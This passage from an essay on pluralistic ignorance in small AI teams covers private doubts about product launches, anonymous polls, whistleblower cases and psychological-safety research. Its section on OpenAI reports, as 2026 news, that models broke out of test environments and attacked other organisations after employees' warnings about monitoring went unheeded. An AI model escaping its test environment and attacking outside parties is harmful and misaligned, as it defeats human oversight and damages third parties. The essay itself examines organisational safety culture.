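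The review also covers studies from 2019 to 2022 in which many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Later studies found much wider awareness. A team that was silent in 2019 may therefore have had few doubts to hide, while a silent team today is more likely to include people who know what could go wrong. Even so, people who know about a type of risk may not think a particular release is too dangerous.

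For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies. The interviews predate ChatGPT, but these start-ups come closer to a founder-led team. Thirteen of the entrepreneurs treated "AI" as a term that had no precise technical meaning but helped to impress investors and customers. They resented rivals who used the label without doing the technical work, but admitted to using the same marketing tactics.

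One entrepreneur said that outsiders wanted to see an accuracy of at least 90%. If necessary, the company would reach that figure by counting a prediction as correct when the right answer was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another entrepreneur had trained his models on more varied data so that they would work better in practice, and found that his results then looked worse than those of competitors with easier data.

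The entrepreneurs publicly went along with something they privately disliked, as Katz and Allport's fraternity members may have done. But this concerned marketing, and the interviews do not show whether their rivals, investors or staff privately disliked it too. If a founder habitually sounds more certain to investors than the tests justify, the same tone in a launch meeting is poor evidence that the founder has no doubts. The entrepreneurs said they kept to high scientific standards internally, but the interviews did not include their employees, so it is harder to judge whether staff heard careful claims or the investor pitch.

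Employees at the largest laboratories may not know how to raise a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, interviewed current and former insiders and reported in *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One knew little about the procedures and said that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

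One of Miller and McFarland's confused students could have made that remark, and the insider could mislead her colleagues in the same way by not asking. Another insider expected official reports to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Both quotations are anonymous, come from a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and appear without a count of how many people AIWI interviewed, so they only illustrate what some insiders think.

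AIWI has also been running a proper survey, designed with Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and promises a report. It was still open in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, so it should provide much more evidence about fear and futility. Its usefulness for studying pluralistic ignorance depends on whether it includes questions about what staff think their colleagues believe, which AIWI does not list among the topics. It also leaves out small companies.

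### The warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

Journalists have learned far more about people who spoke than about people who didn't, and in 2026 much of their reporting was about OpenAI.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a passage from the article quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the two employees said that the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

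OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had internal channels for them, according to a Chinese summary of the story (杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Pusateri also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster.

The two employees did dissent, so silence was not the problem here. The executives might have made the same decision even if everyone at OpenAI had known what everyone else thought about the tests. The case is a good example of futility, and it probably led to more, because an employee who hears that a written warning to the company's leaders changed nothing has less reason to write the next one.

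The number of people who gave warnings is very little guide to how many others were worried. If doubters at OpenAI speak up 60% of the time, two warnings would suggest three or four doubters. If they speak up 5% of the time, two warnings would suggest about 40. Nobody can work out which rate is right from the number who spoke. The warnings we know about are also a biased sample, because a warning makes the news when a disaster follows it. Other warnings may have changed a test plan or turned out to be mistaken, and nobody writes about those.

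Five people told reporters that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI was much smaller then, but already several times the size of the teams considered here.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the matter a "breach of trust" and saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In the same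 article, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public accounts don't settle who is right, but for the people still working there, what they think happened matters most. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, make this point about an earlier case. In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation,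 and that employees notice this too. They want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, but the point holds even if OpenAI's account of both cases is accurate, because an employee can't see the personnel file and may reasonably conclude that objecting is riskier than she had thought.

After dismissals like these, OpenAI's staff probably know why their colleagues are quiet, much as the dictator's adviser did. Silence at the company may therefore have increased after October while pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense decreased, although nobody has measured either.

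The effect could be different in a company of nine, where no news agency will report both sides when a founder dismisses an engineer, and the rest of the team may hear only that it "wasn't working out". Colleagues who suspect the real reason become afraid, while those who believe the founder continue to mistake each other's silence for agreement.

Collections of whistleblower cases have the same limitation as the news, because they include only people who spoke up. AIWI's catalogue of 22 cases from seven AI and technology companies could be very useful for learning what happens to those people, but it can't be used to estimate how many others stay silent.

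### Open letters and anonymous sources

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been joining public campaigns like this one to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

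A public count of supporters can correct people's beliefs about what others think in a way that private grumbling can't. A researcher who thought that hardly anyone in the industry shared her worry about its pace learned that at least 1,100 people did. But the letter doesn't show that she and others had underestimated their colleagues' support. Showing that would have required asking employees in June how many of their colleagues would sign. The letter also doesn't show what the non-signers think. Some presumably disagree, some were afraid, and some never saw it.

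Signing was also different from objecting to a release. The signatories asked a government to help slow the whole industry, including their employers' competitors, so an engineer could sign and still approve her own company's launch without contradicting herself. Company leaders have since said similar things in public, so taking that position hardly defies an employer. But objecting to a launch date usually means disagreeing with someone in the room who is responsible for it.

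Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, comes closer to describing doubts about particular releases. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

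Mills's sources were describing debates inside the companies, and people who are debating a question have at least some idea of what the others think, so this is not a hidden majority, although it resembles one. The sources' anonymity to readers doesn't mean that they were silent at work. Similarly, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff in London are increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they may say about AI in public, but people under such limits can still speak frankly with their colleagues.

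The claim about "many employees" is partly a second-order belief, since Mills's sources were telling her what their colleagues think, and people can be badly wrong about that. They might even have overestimated how many of their colleagues are worried. Worried people probably talk mostly to other worried people, and a journalist writing about worry will tend to meet them.

### Small companies and responsible employees

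One documented case is Humane, a founder-led AI company that made a wearable assistant called the AI Pin. It had about 250 employees at its peak, so it was much larger than Ruth's company. In June 2024, Tripp Mickle and Erin Griffith reported in The New York Times that many current and former employees said the two founders, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, preferred positivity to criticism and disregarded warnings about the device's battery life and power consumption. The employees also said that Humane had dismissed a senior software engineer who raised questions about the product. Chaudhri said that the company encouraged its workers to give feedback.

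Here too, some people raised concerns, and by their account it achieved little. The case also suggests a possible link between a founder's preference for optimism and how much doubt everyone else hears. If critics leave and enthusiasts stay, the remaining doubters hear less and less doubt. But the employees gave their accounts after the product had failed, when it is easy to believe one had predicted the failure, and the reported warnings were more about a disappointing product than a dangerous one.

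Humane's staff need not have been careless for the company to make a bad decision. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that an AI laboratory that followed its financial interests would accept a risk of extinction that nearly all its employees would reject, because the end of the world is no worse for a company's finances than bankruptcy. The laboratory could do this by hiring people whose beliefs happened to suit it, or by relying on a collective action problem, in which each employee who objects or resigns bears all the personal consequences and changes almost nothing. Trusting everyone one knows at a laboratory is therefore not a good reason to trust the laboratory itself.

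The companies' statements are a partial reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. It had already postponed one model over safety concerns, according to News Radio 830 KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). That report covers an essay by David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker who thinks the company needs standards more like those of the nuclear industry.

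Those delays count against the strongest version of the argument, since a company that always followed its short-term financial interests would not have accepted them. They do little to undermine the weaker version, which says that careful employees can't be relied on to produce a careful company. Some employees seem to accept that version. Researchers and others told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to a government, which makes sense if they thought laboratories could not slow down safely on their own.

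Pluralistic ignorance is another way for responsible people to make up an irresponsible company, and it can happen without selective hiring or a conflict between the employees' interests and the owner's. Six of the nine people in Ruth's company wanted to delay the launch, and the founder might have agreed. The collective action problem is also much easier to solve in a small team. A laboratory with thousands of employees can replace an engineer who refuses to work on a release, but a founder can't replace two thirds of the company in two days. The six had plenty of power over the launch, provided they learned in time that they agreed.

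## Measuring private doubt and showing the team the result

A team can ask its members, without a researcher's help, what each would do about a release and how many colleagues she thinks would delay it. Ruth's team could have answered both questions in about ten minutes, and the six doubters would have learned of each other's doubts.

### Running the poll

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write one question about one pending decision, such as "Should we release the shopping agent on Thursday, or wait two weeks to fix the hidden-text problem?" Offer three answers: "release", "wait" and "I haven't read enough to say".
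2. Collect an answer from everyone in private, including the founder.
3. On the same form, ask each person how many of her eight colleagues will answer "wait".
4. Compare the guesses with the answers.
5. Send the totals to everyone at the same moment.

The wording of the question matters because most engineers would say yes to "Do you have any safety concerns?", and the founder would learn nothing about the launch. Wording can also affect how badly people misjudge each other's views. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced earlier evidence that Saudis underestimate support for women working outside the home. When the survey asked about the effect of women's work on the family, the pattern was markedly different. Team members could likewise be right about how many colleagues think the agent has flaws but badly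 wrong about how many would delay the launch because of those flaws.

Mentioning the two weeks is also fairer to the founder, who would have to find the money for another two weeks of salaries. A poll can overstate doubt as well as understate it, because ticking "wait" anonymously has no consequences for the person who does it, and some people may choose it out of general caution.

The team should take the poll before the meeting, because doubts can fade during a calm discussion, as the students' alarm seems to have faded in the smoke-filled room.

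Before seeing the totals, the founder should promise to publish them. If the founder runs the poll and then publishes nothing, the team can guess roughly what the answers were. Everyone should also receive the totals at the same time. If Ruth learns in private that five colleagues agree with her, she still doesn't know whether they have learned it too. If all nine open the same message, she knows the others have seen the totals and can expect some support when she speaks.

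### Calculating the gap

Suppose the founder of Ruth's company doesn't run the poll until the morning after the silent meeting, a day before the release. Six people answer "wait" and three answer "release".

| | Guesses | Average guess | True number among the other eight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with doubts | 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Three without doubts | 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 5.3 |
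| All nine | | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

On average, people on this team think that 1.4 of their colleagues would wait, when the true average is 5.3. The true figure is below six because a doubter shouldn't count herself. In a team of $n$ people with $D$ doubters and an average guess of $\bar{g}$,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{n-1}{n}D - \bar{g}$$

which gives 3.9 people here. Anyone who compares the average guess with six will exaggerate the gap by two thirds of a person.

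The three people without doubts are the most mistaken about what the team thinks of the release. If the founder is one of them, the person with the most power over the release is also one of the most mistaken.

Some gap would appear even if nobody had misread their colleagues. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, note that people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones. A new employee who knew nothing about her colleagues' views might guess four out of eight, and if everyone did that, this team would have a gap of 1.3. The stronger sign of pluralistic ignorance is that all nine people guessed below four, mistaking the majority for a small minority.

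The two totals together help to separate the four reasons for silence:

| People who answer "wait" | Average guess | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 1.4 | False beliefs about colleagues |
| 6 of 9 | About 5 | Fear or futility |
| 1 of 9 | About 1 | Real agreement |
| 0 of 9 | About 4 | People may be hiding their doubts from the poll |

The last combination is easy to overlook, because a founder who sees that nobody reported doubts will probably stop reading. But it's much safer to say that colleagues are worried than to admit to being worried, so frightened team members may be more honest in their guesses about colleagues than in their answers about themselves. An average guess of four needs an explanation, though an average of one would be no cause for alarm, because people overestimate small numbers.

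### Earlier measurements among students and company directors

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller used a similar pair of questions in a 1993 study of drinking at Princeton University. They asked students "How comfortable are you with students' drinking habits?" and then how comfortable they thought the average student was, both on a scale from 1 to 11. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. They also rated themselves as less comfortable than their own friends, which suggests that knowing people personally, as members of a small team do, isn't enough to prevent the mistake.

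Prentice and Miller also found that male students' private attitudes shifted over time towards the opinion they wrongly attributed to everyone else. Doubts that nobody voices can apparently fade, which is another reason to poll early.

Schroeder and Prentice's measure is a little blunt for a team's purposes. New students rated their own comfort with campus drinking at 6.98 on average, and the average student's at 7.76. The gap shows a mistake of about three quarters of a point, but not how many students made it or whether most of them disapproved of campus drinking at all. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of Japanese men's attitudes to paternity leave, identifies a related flaw in subtracting one rating from another. On its six-point scale, a man who is strongly positive (6) and thinks others are slightly positive (4) gets a difference of two points, but so can a man who thinks others are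 against paternity leave. A team can avoid both problems by counting people instead of comparing ratings.

An older survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz asked students to choose one of five statements to describe their own view of drinking and one to describe the general attitude on campus. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two most permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two for the campus.

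All of this concerns large student populations. The closest measurement in small groups that make real decisions comes from company boards. *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) reports a survey of outside directors (those who don't work for the company) at medium-sized American firms. When a firm was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of the others shared their worries about its strategy. Directors who underestimated this were less likely to raise their worries in meetings, and their boards were less likely to change course.

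A board, like a founder-led team, is a small group of people who meet repeatedly, usually with a chief executive in the room who is attached to the plan. But outside directors see each other only a few times a year, so they have less chance to learn each other's views, and they have less to fear because they don't depend on the chief executive for a living. The study was also a survey rather than an experiment. A domineering chief executive could both make directors misjudge one another and keep the firm on its old course, in which case correcting the directors' beliefs might not change much.

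Directors also keep quiet for reasons other than pluralistic ignorance. Corporate Board Member's *Breaking The Echo Chamber* cites a PwC survey of more than 700 directors, over half of whom said they didn't feel comfortable expressing dissent in the boardroom.

Westphal and Bednar also found that the mistake was most common on boards whose outside directors had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. The psychologist Benoît Monin told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the thought-provoking part, since people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. The finding fits the idea that a team is better protected when its members talk frankly over lunch. It is also consistent with the earlier guess that a friendly, admired founder increases the risk. The friendships in the study were among the people who might object, and members of a team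 can be fond of their founder while barely knowing each other.

### Why publishing a number can make people speak

If publishing the total works, it does so by changing how many people each doubter expects to agree with her, since it adds no information about the agent. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds as collections of people who each join in once enough others have. On a team, a person's speaking threshold is the number of fellow doubters she needs to know of before she will voice her own doubt.

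Suppose the six doubters have thresholds of 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, meaning the number of fellow doubters each must know of before she will speak. If one of them speaks anyway, the others each know of only one fellow doubter, so nobody joins her. The founder reasonably concludes that one person has a problem with the launch. If the founder instead publishes the total number of doubters, each doubter learns that she has five fellow doubters. All six are then ready to speak, because the highest threshold is four.

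Now suppose the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. If one of the two people with a threshold of 1 speaks first, the other follows. Once those two have spoken, the person with a threshold of 2 joins them. That makes three, which is enough for the two people with a threshold of 3. Five people have then spoken, and the last person needed only four. In this team, everyone's doubts can come out without a poll if someone speaks first.

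Only two people differ between the two teams, by one step each, so even a founder who knew everyone well could hardly tell the teams apart. A founder therefore can't infer much from nobody backing up the last person to object. A team that once argued frankly after a single objection may also stay silent next time if one or two easy-going members have left.

In the first team, any two doubters who spoke up together would also have started a chain of others voicing their doubts. If two worried colleagues find each other and talk before the meeting, their conversation can therefore partly substitute for a poll.

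The poll can work even if it undercounts the doubters. If three of the six doubters were too nervous to answer honestly, the published total would be three. Each honest doubter would then know of two others, and each nervous one would know of three. In the first team, that would still be enough for somebody to speak up, whichever three lied, and the rest would follow.

Something similar happened in the mid-1990s on the nine-member board of PEERS, a group campaigning to legalise needle exchange in Denver. At the urging of one outspoken member, the board spent months of meetings discussing how to run an illegal programme. Mary Seawell, the group's vice president, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she and the other seven members were uncomfortable about breaking the law, but she had thought she was the only one. When she finally said she was uncomfortable, several others quickly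 agreed.

The quarrel that followed with the outspoken member started the decline that ended PEERS. An anonymous count of members' doubts might have stopped the plan without anyone having to attack it first, though the member who wanted the plan might have been just as angry about the count.

The threshold model makes one doubtful assumption, that an anonymous count reassures people as much as hearing colleagues speak. Even after the team learns that five unnamed colleagues would wait, someone still has to be the first to say so. A doubter who would speak up after two colleagues had spoken might need to see four ticks on a form. Five fellow doubters would be enough to meet that higher threshold, but a team with only three doubters would fall short.

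A person who expects to lose her job for speaking will stay silent however many colleagues agree with her, since the founder can dismiss her anyway. If two of the six team members are in that position, publishing the total may prompt the other four to speak. If all six are, nobody will speak at the meeting, even if the total is accurate.

### What happened when researchers corrected people's beliefs

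The best evidence that disclosure can change what people do comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30. The men in each session lived in the same area and knew, on average, 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". The men were then paid for accurate guesses of how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

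A random half of the men then learned the true number for their session. At the end, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't learned the number, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated the others' support, as one would expect if the number worked by correcting a mistake rather than by reminding people of the subject.

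Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men three to five months later. Among those who hadn't learned the number, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16% of those who had. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was also higher, at about 6% compared with 1%. Employment was higher too, but that difference could be due to chance. These are husbands' reports, but they show that learning a single number can have effects that last for months.

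This experiment is the most like the proposed poll. It used a specific question, private answers, guesses about a particular group of acquaintances, and a true total. The obstacle was also unusually well suited to this approach, because the men seem to have worried about what other men would think, and learning what other men thought removed much of the worry. But Ruth's founder either isn't counted in the total or is only one of nine people counted, and may well dislike the result.

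The Saudi figures also suggest that the gap in Ruth's invented team is unusually large. Men who supported women working underestimated the level of support by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and men who opposed it by 11. In a team of eight, those errors come to about half a person and nine tenths of a person. Ruth's team was out by 3.9 people, or 49 points. Perhaps people misjudge each other more in a meeting where they see everyone stay silent than they do in ordinary neighbourhood life, but nobody has measured this. A founder who runs a real poll may find a gap of one person or less.

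Schroeder and Prentice explained pluralistic ignorance instead of publishing a number. Some students in their first week at Princeton discussed the finding that most students overestimate how comfortable others are with drinking. Others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported 3.10 drinks a week and the second reported 5.05.

The result is encouraging, but it was only just statistically significant. The researchers followed up 143 of the 452 students, because an article about the project in the student newspaper forced them to stop early. They had also assigned whole residential groups to one discussion or the other, but analysed the students as individuals. People who live together tend to drink together, so the evidence is weaker than the significance test indicates.

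Estimates of the average student's comfort fell by similar amounts among students who had learned about pluralistic ignorance and those who had discussed responsible decisions. The groups differed in how the fear of other people's disapproval affected drinking. Among students who had discussed responsible decisions, those who feared disapproval most drank more than average, regardless of what they thought of their peers. That fear made no such difference among students who had learned about pluralistic ignorance. Learning that the campus was less united than it seemed may have been enough to weaken the pressure to conform, as having a single ally was in Asch's experiments.

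Colleges took up the idea on a large scale, usually with posters telling students how little most of their peers drank. The results have been mixed. A three-year trial at 18 American colleges linked such campaigns with lower estimates of other students' drinking and with less drinking. But when Henry Wechsler and colleagues compared colleges across the country, those with campaigns showed no fall in drinking, and some measures of it had risen. Many students didn't believe the posters. Members of a team have more reason to believe their result, since each has seen and answered the question and there are only nine answers to count.

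Even when people believe a result, it may not change what they are willing to do. Geiger and colleagues told a random half of 3,653 people in 11 countries what share of their fellow citizens accepted that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. People in every country had underestimated that share, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the true figure didn't make them more willing to change how they lived or more supportive of government action.

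In a follow-up in Brazil, people who saw the figure raised their estimates by about 11 points compared with people who didn't see it. So in most of the studies with null results, people probably took in the information, but it had little effect on what they wanted to do.

The only outcome that may have changed was people's willingness to tell strangers their opinion on climate change. The effect was tiny, at 0.05 standard deviations, and could have been zero. Still, this outcome was the closest to the purpose of a launch poll. Ruth needs people who already want to wait to say so, even if nobody changes their mind about the agent. That is a smaller effect to expect from a poll result than a change in how somebody lives.

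Whether a total helps may also depend on how strict a team's norms are. In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, pluralistic ignorance rises to a high peak and then falls in "loose" cultures, where people tolerate unusual behaviour. In "tight" cultures, where breaking a norm has serious consequences, it is lower but lasts longer. The researchers recommend publishing accurate polls and information about the benefits of change in loose cultures, and making it safer to speak in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

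A company where people argue with the founder every day is presumably loose, and one where nobody contradicts the founder is presumably tight. If the model applies to teams at all, publishing a total should have more effect in the loose company, while the tight one needs to protect people who speak up. But the model contains no data, and its changes take hundreds or thousands of rounds, which may be too slow for a team with a deadline.

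The recommendation may also underrate polls in strict teams. In the model, people in tight cultures learn little from others' public behaviour because it is a poor guide to private opinion there. A private poll doesn't have that weakness. People in tight cultures also give more weight to what they think others believe, so a poll total they trusted could affect them more than it would affect people elsewhere. An anonymous poll makes answering less risky and corrects mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think, but it doesn't reduce the risk of speaking up afterwards.

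None of these experiments took place in a company whose staff had to disagree with their boss. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that employers experiment with how they report the results of staff attitude surveys, but says more research is needed to show whether this information would change behaviour as it did in Saudi Arabia.

### Anonymity among nine people

A promise of anonymity is hard to keep in a team of nine. If the form has a comment box, colleagues will recognise the person who writes "w/" for "with" or puts two spaces after a full stop. The subject of a comment can also identify its author. The simplest remedy is to leave out the comment box and ask only for two ticked boxes and a number, because those answers reveal very little about who gave them.

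The survey software may also reveal who gave each answer, because a founder who owns the company's account may be able to see email addresses or when each answer arrived. Even a founder who would never look can't prove that to the team, and people who suspect that the founder will see their answers will tick "release".

Sharing the total can also expose people. In a team of nine, if the founder answers "release" and the other eight answer "wait", the founder knows what everyone else said. If only one person answers "wait", the founder can't be certain who it was, but a guess is often enough, and one person is much easier to punish than six. If the team repeats the poll while one engineer is on holiday and the number of "wait" answers drops from six to five, everyone can make a fair guess about her answer.

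Employers often deal with this by withholding results for any group below a minimum size, such as five people. In a team of nine, that rules out separate totals for engineers and everyone else, because one of the two groups would have fewer than five people. In a team of four, it rules out the poll. Even in a group that meets the minimum, a unanimous result reveals everyone's answer, so the team should also agree in advance to report very low and very high totals as ranges, such as "0 to 2" and "7 to 9".

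When many people have doubts, reporting a range instead of an exact count loses almost no useful information. Every doubter who sees "7 to 9" knows that at least six others share her doubt. When few people have doubts, the founder can't tell from the range whether there are two doubters or none. That difference can matter because one of the two may be the only person who understands the fault, so someone with a lone doubt needs another way to raise it.

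An outside collector solves more of these problems. Someone who doesn't work for the company receives the answers, adds them up, sends out the totals and deletes the rest. The founder should agree in writing never to ask for the individual answers, and the collector shouldn't be an investor who wants the launch to happen. One objection to anonymity, raised in *Confidentiality and anonymity in teams* by Cardenas, Bennett and O'Rourke, is that nobody can talk to an anonymous person about her concern. The collector can meet this objection by asking doubters for their reasons and rewriting them in neutral words.

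Cardenas and colleagues also describe confidants who hear a colleague's worry, decide that it is important, and pass it on without asking, in order to help. A collector who tells the founder "I can't say who, but you should really talk to whoever ran that test" has made the same mistake. The collector must share nothing beyond the totals unless the person who wrote it has approved the wording.

Randomised response protects people's answers even if they don't trust whoever collects them. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the general idea in 1965. In one common version, each person secretly rolls a die before answering. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers "wait", anyone who rolls a 6 answers "release", and everyone else tells the truth. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "wait" was truthful or forced by the die, but with enough people the forced answers roughly cancel out.

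Nine is not enough people. If $W$ is the number who answer "wait", the estimated number of real doubters is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{W - 9/6}{4/6} = 1.5W - 2.25$$

Each answer has a 1 in 6 chance of being the opposite of the truth, so $W$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{5}{6}}$, or 1.1 people. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.7 people. If the team has six real doubters, there is a 17% chance that the estimate will show them as a minority, and if it has only three, there is the same chance that the estimate will show a majority. In a company of 500, the estimated share of doubters would have a standard error of only about 2.5 percentage points.

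The protection isn't very good either. Suppose the founder thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth has doubts and then learns that she answered "wait". The chance rises to 83%, because people with doubts give that answer five times as often as people without them. More forced answers would protect Ruth better but make the total even less reliable.

Bursztyn and colleagues used another way to hide individual answers in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Some of the men saw a list of opinions and reported only how many they agreed with. For a random half of these men, the list included the opinion about women's work. The difference between the two halves' averages gave an estimate of 80% support, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly. This method wouldn't work with nine people, because groups of four and five are too small to compare. But the similar results suggest that ordinary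 anonymity was enough to get honest answers, at least when no employer would read them.

Of the three methods, an outside collector using tick-box questions and ranges at the extremes is best for a team of nine. Randomised response loses too much accuracy, and a minimum group size is useful only as an extra rule for the collector.

Anonymous channels do seem to help people raise things they wouldn't say openly, even at AI companies. Chris Lakin describes an AI lab where an anonymous tool drew ten times as many questions as people asked openly in meetings. This is an anecdote, and asking a question is easier than opposing a launch. Cardenas and colleagues caution that a need for anonymity can itself be a sign of low psychological safety, and recommend that teams work on that at the same time. If a team still relies on secret polls after three years, its founder should probably look into the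 reason.

### When the poll finds real agreement

Sometimes eight people will answer "release", one will answer "wait", and the average guess of how many answered "wait" will be about one. In that case the team agrees and knows it, and the founder should not assume there are hidden doubters.

The agreement alone is still very weak evidence that the agent is safe. The first thing to check is how many people chose "I haven't read enough to say", and how many more would have chosen it if they had been honest. If all eight engineers have read the test and accept the risk, their agreement is good evidence, but if six of them are trusting the two who read it, the team has only about two opinions. A short note on what the test did and how often the agent failed, followed by a second look at the risk, would help such a team more than another poll.

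The lone doubter may also be right, since she may have run the test or worked somewhere that released a similar product. The collector can reach her without naming her, so the founder can ask through the collector what evidence would settle the matter, then have an outside tester look for it before the launch. She may change her mind if the tester finds that the agent buys the wrong thing once in ten thousand purchases, but if the rate is one in fifty, the other eight team members should change theirs.

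The poll is advisory, so a founder can go ahead even after six people have answered "wait". A secret ballot at the moment of decision is a separate tool. The founder should keep the dated totals whatever they decide. If the release later goes wrong, several people will remember having had doubts, and whoever conducts the post-mortem can check how many people reported doubts at the time.

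## How a founder's reactions change what people say

After a poll like the one on Ruth's team, someone still has to object in front of the founder. Whether anyone does depends partly on what happened to the last person who brought the founder bad news. The research on this, most of it about psychological safety, comes from hospitals, a furniture maker, a drug company and some banks, not from small AI companies.

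### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared detected medication error rates in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors where nurses thought well of their manager and their unit, but found more. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make over ten times as many errors as the worst.

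Puzzled, Edmondson brought in a second researcher to interview and observe staff in the same units, without revealing her results or hypothesis. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said mistakes were natural and documenting them was normal. In other units, managers punished mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes one nurse: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

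Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 5%. The first unit reports 16 errors and the second reports 2, so the more dangerous unit looks eight times safer. Her study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors went undetected in them, so her explanation depends heavily on the interviews.

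A founder can't tell how risky a product is just by counting objections. Six launches without an objection could mean that all six products were sound or that the team had given up objecting. If objections triple after the founder starts taking bad news better, it is probably because people are more willing to object rather than because the products have become three times as dangerous. A bonus for a quarter without incidents would be a particularly bad idea, since the easiest way to earn it is to stop reporting incidents.

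Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that these differences reflect the culture of small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, rather than that of a whole hospital. That makes the finding easier to apply to a company of nine, although a founder, unlike a nurse manager, is also an owner.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, surveyed 427 people on 51 teams at an American maker of office furniture. They rated the accuracy of seven statements about their team on a scale from 1 to 7. In paraphrase, the statements were:

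- The team often holds mistakes against people. (reversed)
- Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
- People sometimes reject others for being different. (reversed)
- Taking a risk on this team is safe.
- Asking other members for help is difficult. (reversed)
- Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine me.
- My teammates value and use my particular skills.

"Reversed" means that agreement lowers the score. The risk here is social, such as looking stupid, but a team that took reckless chances with its customers' money could also agree that taking risks is safe.

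Edmondson also measured learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and speaking up to test assumptions. Managers outside each team, who received its work, rated its learning and performance separately.

| Measure | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|
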